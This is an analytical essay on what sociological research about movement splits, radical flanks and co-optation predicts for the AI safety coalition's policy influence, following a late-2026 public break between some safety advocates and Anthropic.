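# What movement schisms predict for the AI safety coalition's policy influence

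## What a movement split is and who makes up the AI safety coalition

A social movement is a loose body of people and organisations who work together, often for decades, to change laws, institutions or public attitudes. Its members argue about what to demand, which tactics to use, and whether to deal with the government or industry they hope to change, and some of those arguments end in a split. Sociologists and political scientists have studied splits in the labour, civil rights, feminist and anti-nuclear movements, largely to find out whether a divided movement loses influence on policy.

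The AI safety coalition consists of the researchers, advocacy groups, funders, company staff and protest groups that seek policy to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 some of the coalition's prominent figures openly broke with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had long counted these figures among its closest allies. Whether such a dispute weakens the coalition's influence on governments depends partly on how one defines "split" and "influence".

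### Factions, schisms and coalitions

Activists can disagree for years without parting. Sociologists call this infighting, and Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019), in *Infighting and Insurrection*, distinguish it from a split because people who quarrel inside a movement keep their ties to one another, and the quarrel may help them work out what they stand for. A *faction* is an organised group within a movement that disagrees with others in it over aims or methods. A *schism*, or split, happens when factions form separate organisations or publicly end their cooperation. In the early years of the National Organization for Women, an American feminist group, conservative members from Ohio formed a faction that opposed its decision to support abortion rights. The disagreement became a schism when they walked out of a conference and later formed the Women's Equity Action League.

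The distinction between internal conflict and formal schism matters when reading the older research. William Gamson's 1975 study of 53 American protest groups, which did much to give splits their bad reputation, used formal schism as its only measure of conflict. Its figures therefore cannot distinguish groups that fought hard internally but stayed together from groups that hardly fought.

A *coalition* is an alliance of separate groups that pursue a shared goal while disagreeing on other issues. In March 2026, an unusually broad coalition, ranging from the conservative figure Steve Bannon to progressives, labour unions and faith groups, issued 34 principles on AI, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The AI safety coalition is looser. It has no membership list or joint platform, so its splits are harder to spot than a walkout from a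 conference.

### Tactics and wings

*Insider tactics* seek change through access to decision-makers, while *outsider tactics* seek it through public pressure. The political scientist Jack Walker drew a similar distinction among American interest groups, separating lobbying, litigation and electioneering from efforts to win publicity and shape public opinion. In AI, employment is also an insider tactic, since many people concerned about the risks have taken jobs in government or at AI companies. An AI policy specialist who briefs a legislator is using an insider tactic. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes an outsider tactic, the hunger strike that 22-year-old Elliot Callender held outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, which reached its tenth day on 2 December 2026.

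Many organisations both work with policymakers and campaign to the public. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, works on policy proposals with politicians and also pays popular video creators to spread its message, because their videos can reach far more people than its own. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), all the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million.

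A movement's *moderate wing* has demands or tactics that audiences find more acceptable than those of its *radical flank*. In the 1980s American campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals, moderates lobbied politely for gradual cuts in weapons spending, while radicals broke into secure sites, poured their own blood on weapons and hammered on them. Kretschmer describes in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* how the two wings fought for control while progress stalled.

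Whether a group seems radical or moderate depends on who is looking and what they compare it with. PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI, will seem radical to someone who compares it with Washington lobbyists and fairly moderate to someone who compares it with activists who block motorways.

A radical flank can help or hurt a movement's moderates, and scholars call this the *radical flank effect*. In the standard example of a gain, from Herbert Haines's work on the civil rights movement of the 1960s, alarmed elites gave more support to mainstream organisations as Black Power groups rose. Kretschmer uses the term only for such gains. Cathy Rogers, of the research group Social Change Lab, warned of the opposite in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, saying that violence by a few can leave a whole movement feeling "tarnished".

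### Four kinds of policy influence

"Influence" is too blunt a word for what movements win and lose. In a 2004 review of research on advocacy organisations, Andrews and Edwards (2004) divided it according to the stages of making policy. Four of their categories matter here. (They add a fifth, a lasting shift in the priorities of political institutions, but treat it as the accumulated result of the others.)

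- *Access* is a place among the people whom officials consult.
- *Agenda* influence is an effect on what the public and officials debate.
- Influence on the *text of law* shows in what a statute or regulation requires.
- Influence on *enforcement* shows in how officials apply the rules afterwards.

A movement can have one of these without the next. PauseAI gained access when it held a conference at the European Parliament, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with its position and asked for more public support. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by the organisation's leaders da Rui and Fournes, presents this as evidence that a convinced politician will still do nothing if no voters are pressing her. It is one anecdote, told by people raising money for a remedy, but the gap it describes between agreement and action is real.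 Access is also a weak measure because, as Andrews and Edwards note, it is hard to tell real influence from *co-optation*, in which the access, money or status that a group gets from those it wants to change weakens its demands.

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to the risk surged within days, and that the heads of leading AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown. Few lobbyists ever influence the agenda on that scale, but the attention changed no law by itself. By contrast, safety advocates working inside regulatory bodies helped put testing and transparency requirements into the European Union's AI Act of 2024 with little public campaigning.

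Enforcement is the least visible of the four. Officials can make a good law ineffective by applying it weakly, so somebody has to keep watching them after media attention fades. According to research cited by Andrews and Edwards, American campaigners against toxic waste gained real leverage by sitting on local regulatory bodies, whereas the American antinuclear movement pursued one overarching goal.

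A split can raise one kind of influence and lower another because different people are good at these different jobs. A faction that leaves in protest may get an issue onto the news, but its departure may also make policymakers less receptive to the remaining lobbyists, or leave too few people to monitor a law once it passes. The closest quantitative evidence in Andrews and Edwards' review concerns protest against the Vietnam War. Doug McAdam and Yang Su found that disruptive protest made members of Congress more likely to vote for peace but reduced congressional activity on the war. They compared disruptive protest with moderate protest, not divided movements with united ones. Still, a study of only the votes or only the activity would have missed one of these effects.

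### The parts of the AI safety coalition

*Company safety staff* work at the firms that build the most capable AI systems, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They have asked for and won substantial computing power for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Their position is odd because their employers are also the companies that the rest of the coalition wants governments to restrain. Seven OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough.

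*Research institutes* study the risks from outside the companies, and several now also campaign. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco combines research with training for newcomers and public advocacy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes one of the coalition's largest demands. It has drafted an international agreement to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft lists sanctions and asset restrictions among the steps states may take against violators. If those fail, the draft recognises a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities building such a system.

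*Policy advocates* spend most of their time on legislators. They include ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group whose demand is much closer to ordinary politics. It opposes *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It worked with the campaign groups Demand Progress and Public Citizen to gather more than 25,000 petitions against a freeze on state AI laws, according to its *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption*.

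PauseAI is the best documented of the *protest groups*. It wants a pause in the development of advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately through a binding treaty. Da Rui and Fournes put its total resources since 2023 at about $600,000, spread over more than 15 countries, and its largest demonstration at 300 people in London. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders and approach, though the existence of two PauseAI groups is not in itself evidence of a schism. Stop AI, which is smaller and more confrontational, campaigns against superintelligence.

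*Funders* seldom march or testify, and exert influence mostly by choosing whom to fund. Their goals are therefore easier to infer from their grants than from their statements. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna support. Another is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relies heavily on Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. A group that depends on one grant after another, such as PauseAI, has to consider which tactics funders prefer.

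### Where AI ethics groups stand

Another set of organisations works on harms that AI systems already cause, a field often called AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared papers from AI ethics and AI safety. It found that biased algorithms, fairness, working conditions and the environment were prominent in ethics research, while catastrophic risk and techniques for inspecting the inner workings of AI models appeared in safety research. Researchers in the two fields do not mix much either. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed a network of more than 6,000 papers and found strong clustering within each field and only fragile links between them.

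Part of the dispute is over the word "safety". The philosophical paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against reserving it for catastrophes. It says the narrow definition excludes experts on present harms when politicians ask for advice on AI safety, and lets companies talk about distant dangers while resisting rules that would bind them now. In the terms used above, this is a complaint about access, because one group's definition determines who gets consulted.

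Although the researchers are distant from one another, advocates have wanted the same law. The AI Now Institute, a research group focused on present harms, signed Demand Progress' *Letter Opposing AI State Preemption* (2025), and Demand Progress is also a partner of Americans for Responsible Innovation in the petition. Opposition to preemption is thus a *shared demand*, a specific policy that people support together while they disagree about other things. They can have different reasons for supporting it. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, talks about jobs, air, water and children, while MIRI's treaty is about extinction.

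Such agreement has limits. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by passionate people with a poor grasp of the problem, citing the quarrel over data centres' water use as an example. PauseAI's leaders say they will not ally with anyone they expect to foster violence.

### Three recurring disputes

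Most of the coalition's internal arguments concern how much to demand, whether to press from inside or outside, or how close to be to the AI companies. The answers tend to correlate, but a single scale from moderate to radical would be misleading because, in practice, a group can be moderate on one question and radical on another.

The coalition's demands range from preserving state laws, through a ban on *recursive self-improvement* (the use of AI systems to build still more powerful ones without human direction), to MIRI's treaty. The underlying disagreement is about how hard the technical problem is. People who think careful engineering will probably be enough have little reason to ask for a worldwide ban, but transparency rules are unlikely to satisfy those who think nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.

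Groups with drastic demands can still use conventional tactics. MIRI combines such a demand with the respectable work of treaty drafting, and PauseAI says its protests are meant to show politicians how many voters care, not to defy the authorities. People disagree about tactics because they judge politicians differently. Da Rui and Fournes think many politicians already accept the argument but lack an incentive to act. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would fill the debate with unworkable proposals and tie serious organisations to protesters whom others regard as cranks. Both views could be right about different politicians.

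The argument about companies is over whether a safety-minded firm is an ally or just another competitor in the race. Anthropic says it wants companies to compete on safety. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US complains that some colleagues in the field still sort the companies into good and bad when all of them are running the same race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, connects this to the argument over demands, saying that Anthropic looks great to people who think its methods can solve the problem, but that the outlook is grim for people who think the problem goes well beyond those methods.

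People who agree about a company may still disagree about other things. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November. The statement calls on readers to reject Anthropic's claim to be a safe company. Its signatories include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI; Rumman Chowdhury, well known for her work on AI ethics; and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster.

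Whether the statement marks a schism depends on whether Anthropic counts as part of the coalition. If Anthropic is only part of the industry that the coalition wants to regulate, its critics have changed their minds about a target, which movements often do. But the coalition includes company staff, many of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and some of the people who have now broken with the firm used to work with them. If these ties make Anthropic part of the coalition, the split is internal.

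## How a split can raise or lower influence

In the 1970s and early 1980s, sociologists who studied protest mostly thought that splits killed movements. Later researchers found splits that did little harm and a few that helped. A single split can both help and harm a movement, because it affects activists, lawmakers, opponents and the public differently.

### How splits do harm

Activists have little time and money, and fighting former colleagues leaves them less of both for persuading officials. Doug McAdam traced this process in his 1982 history of black protest in America. As Ghaziani and Kretschmer summarise it, disputes produced more organisations, whose competition and growing hostility made joint action less likely and left each group politically weaker. In Gamson's view, nearly every group has internal quarrels, and the groups that fail are those without a workable way to settle them.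 He based this on his data about 53 groups. If he is right, a movement should worry less about how often its members disagree than about whether they have a procedure for settling disagreements.

Infighting can also keep a movement out of a policy debate. American feminists fought one another over pornography in the 1980s and 1990s, and the sociologist Nancy Whittier found that this kept their organisations largely out of the main policy campaigns on the subject. Religious conservatives could then present the issue in their own terms with little feminist criticism, and feminists lost influence over the agenda.

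A divided movement also makes it harder for legislators to learn what its members would accept and whether voting for it would satisfy anyone. If one faction calls a bill a breakthrough and another calls it a sham, a legislator learns little from either, and she has an excuse to do nothing if she prefers that. In *The Structure of Social Movements*, Gerlach (2001) reports that he and Virginia Hine studied several movements in the late 1960s and found that most were loose networks with many leaders and no chain of command. The leaders of one protest could agree to end it in return for concessions, but they could not stop anyone from starting another, so officials could not be sure that concessions would end the protests. Gerlach thought this form of organisation suited movements well but conceded that it makes settlements difficult.

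In 1981, American activists formed the June 12 Coalition to prepare for a United Nations meeting on the nuclear arms race. They fought over whether to demand only a freeze on nuclear weapons or to address a much wider range of injustices. Patrick Lacefield, one of the leaders, feared that the extra issues were keeping the movement from a concrete win. Kretschmer reports that the demonstrations were still enormous. This suggests that a divided movement can draw large crowds, but it may have less influence on the text of laws, since a crowd with many demands leaves legislators guessing which one to meet.

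Opponents can exploit a split or help cause one. Governments have infiltrated groups, planted hostile news stories and smeared leaders, and activists have then fallen out over how to respond. A company can get a similar result just by choosing which groups to negotiate with. When supporters of the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies responsibly managed forests, put pressure on the American timber industry, the industry's trade association set up its own scheme with several nonprofits. The scheme was a response to activist pressure (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016, *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*), but it also meant that campaigners who thought the industry's standards too weak had to attack something other nonprofits had joined. Whether the industry had made a concession or divided its critics depends on how good the standards were.

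One wing of a movement can also discredit another, which is called the negative radical flank effect. Officials and journalists often judge groups by category, so an outrage by one group lowers the standing of every group they associate with it. Grandy and Hiatt (2023) point out in *The Radical Flank Revisited* that politicians may have reasons to encourage the confusion. When extremists in the American anti-abortion movement burned down clinics, politicians used the violence to discredit moderate groups as well, and those who already wanted to refuse the moderates had a pretext to do so.

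In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, Chenoweth and Schock (2015) study campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence and list further ways an armed flank can hurt a movement. It can give the authorities an excuse to repress everybody, frighten ordinary people out of protesting, and drive away outside supporters. These effects depend largely on violence, so a dispute between lobbyists and peaceful protesters would produce them only weakly, if at all.

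### How splits can help

Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* defines a group as radical or moderate by how legitimate outside audiences see its aims, rhetoric and tactics. A group can therefore become moderate without changing, if a more extreme one appears. Many Americans once regarded the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which worked for legal and political change, as radical. After the Black Panther Party began armed patrols that challenged the police, the NAACP looked moderate. In 1975, Jo Freeman described a similar effect in the American women's movement. Lesbian and socialist feminists pushed for more than the National Organization for Women would ask for, and she thought this strengthened the larger group's bargaining position.

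Radicals can help moderates in two ways that people often confuse. Through contrast, officials and donors who have seen the radicals find the moderates more reasonable and are readier to meet or fund them. Through threat, officials concede something to the moderates to end a crisis or head off the radicals' larger demands, even if they like the moderates no better than before. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan 1990), a review of Haines's book on the civil rights movement, reports his observation that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and that these laws met old demands of the NAACP and the National Urban League. The timing fits Haines's theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the moderates' own campaigns had finally succeeded.

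Baron and colleagues built a mathematical model of the threat. Two firms compete to work with a cooperative activist group, which can take only one partner and gives that partner benefits worth *r*, such as an endorsement. A confrontational group then attacks the other firm, doing damage worth *h*. The chosen firm therefore gains *r* and avoids losing *h*. If the cooperative group has no favourite, and both firms know it, each will offer concessions worth *r* + *h*. Each one-unit increase in the threatened damage raises the offers by one unit, even if the cooperative group does nothing new and looks no more reasonable than before. When Baron and colleagues had people play the game online, bigger threats brought higher offers, and the players' perceptions of one another mattered little. The result assumes that working with the cooperative group protects a firm from attack, which may not be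 true in real movements.

A split can also let groups specialise. Gerlach argued that a variety of groups allows a movement to do different things and reach different people. In 1990 the environmental group Earth First! ran Redwood Summer, a campaign against logging in California. Some participants later left the forest protests to organise support for a referendum on protecting the forests, which needed votes from people who might never have joined a protest. Specialisation does not always require a split, though. Kretschmer notes that large formal organisations often let committees pursue their own issues with their own tactics. A separate organisation helps most when one job damages the credibility that another needs, as when a group's blockades make its lobbyists unwelcome. Olzak and Ryo, in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, say that sociologists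 often assert the benefits of such diversity but rarely test them. Groups that compete for the same donors and reporters may also move to the extremes to find a niche, which sets them apart from their allies but may not help those allies.

A new group can also keep people in the movement whom the old one would have lost. Ohio members of the National Organization for Women left over abortion and founded the Women's Equity Action League, which took in women who were uncomfortable with such polarising issues. A few years later the League adopted abortion rights itself, so the split may have kept these women in the movement long enough for their views to change. Nobody knows how many would otherwise have given up activism. Gerlach says that rival leaders recruit harder because they compete for followers, money and attention, and that most splits happen while a movement is growing. He thought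 that splits contribute to growth, but growth could equally cause the splits. Kretschmer notes that factions have less reason to stay together when money and members are plentiful, and that observers pay more attention to splits when a movement is declining.

### Why organisations moderate or break apart

The sociologists Max Weber and Robert Michels argued that as a movement organisation acquires staff and a budget, its leaders come to value its survival and their own positions, and soften its goals to protect both. Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued in 1966 that this was only one possibility. Depending on pressure from members and the outside world, an organisation might also shrink, merge, split or become more radical.

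Zald and Ash traced many splits to the rules of membership. An *inclusive* organisation asks little of its members, tolerates a range of opinions and lets them belong to other groups. An *exclusive* one puts newcomers through a long trial period, demands much of their time and expects them to accept its principles and leaders. They predicted that exclusive organisations would split more often. A dissenter in an inclusive group can stay and pursue her own ideas elsewhere, but in an exclusive group she must submit or leave.

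The search for funding can also start a split. Leaders who want stable funding in a crowded field may make their organisation more moderate or more radical. Members who joined for the old position then no longer know what the group stands for, and some may leave.

Co-optation is the form of moderation that activists fear most. The sociologist Philip Selznick described it in 1949 as a way for an institution to protect itself by bringing potential opponents into its own decision-making. Gamson later used the word more narrowly, for a group that wins acceptance from its opponents but none of the things it asked for. Co-optation can happen without bribery. A group gets regular meetings with officials, or a grant, and hires people whose work depends on that access or money. It then avoids demands and tactics that might endanger the relationship, often before anyone has complained. The moderates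 in the American nuclear freeze campaign kept to polite lobbying because they thought it was the only way to keep elected officials receptive, and they may have been right. Co-optation is hard to identify because outsiders can't easily tell whether a group has become timid or has learned what it can win.

Funding from sympathisers can have a similar effect. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Francis (2019) uses the term "movement capture" for funders' influence on the NAACP in the early twentieth century, when it was campaigning against lynching and mob violence. She found that a sympathetic foundation drew the organisation's work away from racial violence and towards education. This was not strictly co-optation, because the NAACP was not trying to change its funders, but its dependence on them worked in the same way.

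A split can make co-optation less or more likely. Critics who leave can say in public what they could only say in meetings before, and an organisation that fears their criticism may hold to its demands. But the organisation also loses the people most likely to object to its next compromise.

### A bargaining example with invented numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers helps show how these mechanisms combine. Suppose lawmakers are considering a moderate bill that would cost an industry 10 and a radical bill that would cost it 100, and at most one can pass. The companies can make a deal with the moderate wing, in which case the moderate bill passes and they pay 10. Or they can refuse and risk either bill passing. They choose whichever option has the lower expected cost.

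Without a radical flank, the moderate bill has a 0.4 chance of passing over the companies' opposition, and the radical bill has a 0.04 chance. If the companies refuse the moderate bill, they lose an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.04 × 100 = 8. This is less than the 10 they would lose by accepting it, so they refuse. The table adds two kinds of radical flank.

| Situation | Chance of moderate bill | Chance of radical bill | Expected cost of refusing | Companies' choice |
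|---|---|---|---|---|
| No radical flank | 0.4 | 0.04 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Refuse |
| Flank makes the radical bill likelier | 0.4 | 0.08 | 4 + 8 = 12 | Deal |
| Flank does so only slightly, and discredits the moderates | 0.2 | 0.05 | 2 + 5 = 7 | Refuse |

If a radical flank doubles the chance that its own bill passes, the moderates get their deal with the companies, even though lawmakers would still almost certainly reject the radical bill. If the flank instead discredits the moderates, they end up worse off than if it had never existed, because the moderate bill is half as likely to pass without the companies' support and the companies have less to fear from refusing a deal.

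The companies deal whenever the chance of the moderate bill plus ten times the chance of the radical bill is greater than 1. So a flank that adds one percentage point to the radical bill's chance increases their incentive to deal as long as it lowers the moderate bill's chance by less than ten points. The factor of ten comes entirely from the invented costs. A group that alarms newspaper readers without making lawmakers more likely to pass the radical bill adds nothing to the companies' expected cost.

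The example also assumes that a deal settles the matter, but Gerlach's account of movements without a chain of command gives some reason to doubt that. Suppose that after a deal, lawmakers might still replace the moderate law with the radical one, with probability *q*. Dealing then has an expected cost to the companies of 10 + 90*q*. If refusing costs them 12, they will deal only when *q* is below about 0.022. Moderates who cannot restrain the radicals may therefore gain nothing from them, even when the radicals frighten the companies.

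Co-optation also spoils the bargain. Suppose the moderates depend on the companies for money or access, and will settle for a voluntary code that costs the companies 3 and satisfies lawmakers. In every row of the table, the companies would rather sign the code than refuse. Where the radicals had frightened them, the companies would have accepted the moderate bill at a cost of 10, so the moderates settle for less than the radicals' pressure could have won.

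### Four conditions for a useful split

Each way the bargain can fail implies a condition that a movement must meet for a split to raise its policy influence. These conditions are predictions to check against evidence. Even in a movement that meets all of them, the factions still waste effort on each other.

A radical flank can raise fear of a radical bill without reducing support for the moderate one only if audiences can tell the two wings apart. McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015), in *Are You One of Those Women?*, studied the campaign for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment in Texas from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. Moderate feminists presented the radicals as their enemies and contrasted their own limited proposal with the sweeping amendment. This won them allies in a conservative legislature, which eventually passed the amendment itself. McCammon and colleagues do not recommend this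 tactic as a first resort and think united movements do better where politicians are open to them. Robnett, Glasser and Trammell (2015), in *Waves of Contention*, found that moderates gain by distancing themselves from radicals when the state is not repressing the movement, and after the movement has won concessions or protest has peaked.

Officials who can tell a movement's moderates from its radicals may still treat them alike. Grandy and Hiatt examined 778 applications for American hydropower licences. Where state regulators had wide discretion, applications that drew both protests and formal objections took about 90 percent longer to win approval. Where regulators had little discretion, such applications won approval about a third faster. Grandy and Hiatt argue that regulators with discretion have to answer for their decisions, so they give the moderates something to quieten the radicals.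 Regulators without it can blame the politicians who wrote the law, and the politicians can dismiss all the activists as extremists. Only 12 percent of the applications drew both kinds of opposition. The study compared tactics rather than organisations, so it is only indirect evidence about splits.

The factions also need *a shared demand*. Radicals can call the moderate bill a useful first step without hurting its chances, but if they campaign against it as a sell-out, they help the companies that oppose it. Kretschmer advises struggling coalitions to narrow their platform to an issue all their members agree on. Members of the June 12 Coalition could disagree about Cuba, abortion and the military budget and still march for a nuclear freeze. A shared demand can make it harder to keep the wings distinct, because the more loudly the radicals support the moderate bill, the easier it is for an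 opponent to call it radical. The test is whether the main factions publicly back the same measure when lawmakers are about to vote on it.

A split's effect also depends on whether opponents can use one faction against another. Private meetings between moderates and companies are not by themselves evidence that a split has done harm, because a radical flank is supposed to help by making opponents negotiate with moderates to avoid the radicals. Stronger evidence of harm would be an opponent quoting one faction to defeat a demand that both support, or winning one faction's endorsement of a weak scheme and then presenting the matter as settled.

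The hardest condition to meet is that *insiders do not depend on their target for money or access*. Insider tactics require access, so some dependence is unavoidable, but it matters whether insiders could do without the relationship. A lobbyist with independent funding and other officials to talk to can walk out of a bad negotiation. An employee who hopes to change an AI company from within relies on it for both her salary and her access, and would lose both by resigning. She may still achieve a lot, but the best evidence of her influence would be a step that required the company to sacrifice something, since it would have taken the easy steps anyway.

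## Statistical studies of divided protest movements

Nearly all movements quarrel, so anyone who looks for a split behind a defeat or a victory will usually find one. Statistical studies reduce this problem by counting many groups, whether they won or lost. The best known is still Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). Gamson drew his 53 groups at random from the hundreds that existed in the United States between 1800 and 1945, as Fuller explains in *What Works?* (2005), so his sample did not favour famous victories or spectacular collapses.

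### Gamson's 53 groups

Gamson judged a group's success by acceptance and new advantages. *Acceptance* meant that its opponents came to treat it as a valid representative of legitimate interests. *New advantages* meant that the people it spoke for gained something during or after its campaign. He called the outcome a full response if a group won both, co-optation if it won only acceptance, preemption (unrelated to the preemption of state laws) if it won only new advantages, and collapse if it won neither. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, points out that Gamson made little use of these four outcomes and mostly analysed acceptance and new advantages separately.

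Fuller reports that 26 of the 53 groups (49 percent) won most or all of the new advantages they sought. What counts as a win is not always clear. The Townsend Movement, which began in 1934, wanted the American government to pay everyone aged sixty or over $200 a month. It never got that, but it influenced the passage of the Social Security Act in 1935. The textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements* uses the case to discuss what success means. A researcher could record a failure because the law fell short of the demand, or a success because old people gained.

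Gamson measured conflict only by whether a group had a formal schism, and groups that had one won less often than groups that did not. He wrote that splits are "a concomitant of failure" (quoted in Ghaziani and Kretschmer), which means only that the two occur together. In the rest of his argument he goes further, saying that groups fail because they cannot manage their conflicts.

In his data, groups that were both centralised and bureaucratic, with power at the top and formal rules and roles, won new advantages 75 percent of the time. Groups that were neither won them 15 percent of the time, according to the student essay *What explains the success or failure of particular social movements?* (2024). Kretschmer reports that centralised groups were also the best at avoiding schism. She gives the later example of the Clamshell Alliance, an American campaign against nuclear power, whose decentralised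 structure could not cope with members who wanted different things and which eventually fell apart.

This makes the schism result harder to interpret. Suppose strong central leadership wins concessions because it can settle on a plan and bargain for the whole group. Centralised groups would then win more and split less, so splits would be correlated with failure even if no split had ever hurt a group's chances.

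### What the reanalyses found

Gamson published his complete data, so other sociologists could check his work. Many of them disliked his use of simple tables that compared two things at a time, such as schism and success. Such tables cannot separate the effect of a schism from the effect of loose organisation. Critics also noted that trade unions made up a large share of the sample, and that one group's success might depend on what happened to another.

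Multivariate analysis, the usual remedy for the problem with the tables, estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with success while holding the others constant. Steedly and Foley (1979) applied it to Gamson's data in *The success of protest groups*. The strongest predictor was whether a group tried to replace or destroy its opponents, and groups that did usually lost. Giugni lists the other predictors in order of importance: the number of a group's alliances, the absence of factionalism, specific and limited goals, and a willingness to use sanctions.

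So schisms were still associated with failure, but having few allies was more strongly associated with it. A group can lose a faction and keep its allies, and it may even gain an ally if the people who leave set up a friendly organisation. The exact ranking is not very reliable, though. Steedly and Foley's models explained most of the variation in success, but with only 53 cases, a model that includes many characteristics can fit well partly by chance.

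The most serious challenge is Jack Goldstone's *The Weakness of Organization* (1980), in which he found that organisation and tactics had no effect on success. In his model, each group has some chance of winning in any given year, however it organises itself, so two groups that won twenty years apart might differ only in luck. If that chance were 5 percent (an invented figure), about 60 percent of groups would not yet have won after ten years and about 21 percent after thirty, because 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 and 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21.

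In Gamson's data, a protest group's luck seemed to come from national crises. Successes clustered in periods of upheaval, and the yearly chance of success was almost the same as the yearly chance of upheaval. On this view, lasting until the next crisis matters more than staying united, and a split does harm mainly if it stops the movement from lasting that long.

Gamson disputed Goldstone's conclusions, and so did Steedly and Foley. In 1992, Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof analyzed three versions of the data: Gamson's original, one with the changes Goldstone had suggested, and one with their own changes. Their results again suggested that avoiding factionalism and not trying to displace the opponent helped groups win new advantages. But they also took Goldstone's point about circumstances seriously, and called for a model that included both a group's strategy and the constraints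 around it.

The link between schism and failure therefore holds in all the reanalyses except Goldstone's. But they all use the same 53 groups, so their agreement means only that the pattern does not depend on Gamson's simple tables. It is not evidence about groups formed after 1945 or groups unlike trade unions. A union that splits may lose some of the people it needs for a strike. A split also harms an advocacy group, which loses staff and donors, but the group's power never depended on members stopping work.

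Gamson also recorded what happened to groups, while the question about policy influence concerns whole movements. A split can ruin a group and still leave the movement with more members or a wider range of tactics, but Gamson's data would show only the group's ruin.

### Many organisations, one claim

Olzak and Ryo measured how varied goals and tactics were across the whole American civil rights movement, and how this changed over time. A wider range of goals made the policy outcomes the movement wanted more likely, and a wider range of tactics raised the rate of protest. Goals and tactics also became more varied as the movement gained organisations and resources and staged more protests. This complicates the result, because a movement with more resources and more protests probably has a better chance of winning anyway.

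A movement can also become diverse without a schism. The NAACP won cases in court, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee brought young people into risky sit-ins, and the Congress of Racial Equality sponsored the Freedom Rides against segregated buses. Fuller doubts that any one organisation could have achieved what they did together. But none of them began as a breakaway faction of another, so the findings are better evidence of the value of having several organisations than of the cost of creating them through a fight.

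In other research, Alessandro Piazza and Dan Wang found that American protests against nuclear energy won the most concessions when protesters voiced a single common grievance, as Chupaska reports in *Successful Protests Require Diversity and Focus* (2020). Gamson had similarly found that the single-issue groups he studied did better than those with several issues.

These results are compatible if one distinguishes a movement from a protest. A movement can contain organisations with many different goals while each of its protests asks for one thing, which is roughly the arrangement that a shared demand makes possible. However, protesters with a single demand may win more often partly because they ask for less, since one demand is usually easier to grant than five.

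Broad interests may also cause splits. In a 2019 study with Hayagreeva Rao and Sarah Soule, Wang found that groups in movements whose interests become too broad tend to splinter and take up causes far from their original purpose, which leads to further division. He sees the 2017 Women's March as an example. Some of its groups cared about issues at the edge of women's rights, such as climate change, and he thinks the resulting divisions help explain why so little political action followed. This is his interpretation of a single case, which he did not compare with a more focused march.

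Faunalytics' *What Makes A Successful Protest Movement?*, which summarises a review of protest research, reports limited evidence for the effects of a clear message and a united front.

### Movements for self-determination

Political scientists have studied division most closely in self-determination movements, in which a national or ethnic group seeks autonomy or independence from a state. Many of these movements contain rival organisations, and researchers can record when a government grants concessions such as a regional parliament or language rights.

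In *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede* (2011), Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham found that states made concessions to divided movements more often than to united ones. The more divided the movement, the more likely it was to receive concessions. But concessions to united movements more often ended the dispute.

Cunningham's explanation is that a divided movement competes with the state while its factions compete with each other. A government can use a concession to strengthen moderates against their rivals, and it can learn from the factions' reactions who is willing to settle. The concession can be worth making even if it doesn't satisfy everybody. In the bargaining example with invented numbers, the companies refused to deal if there was more than a small chance that radicals would reopen the bargain. The governments she studied seem less worried about that, perhaps because they offer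 less.

In *The Structure of Success* (2014), Peter Krause studied 17 campaigns by the Palestinian and Algerian national movements and found that movements did best when a single group dominated them. Such a group can expect to rule the new state, so it has reason to concentrate on winning. Where several strong groups compete, each also worries about which of them will gain power, and may prefer a setback for the movement to a victory that benefits a rival.

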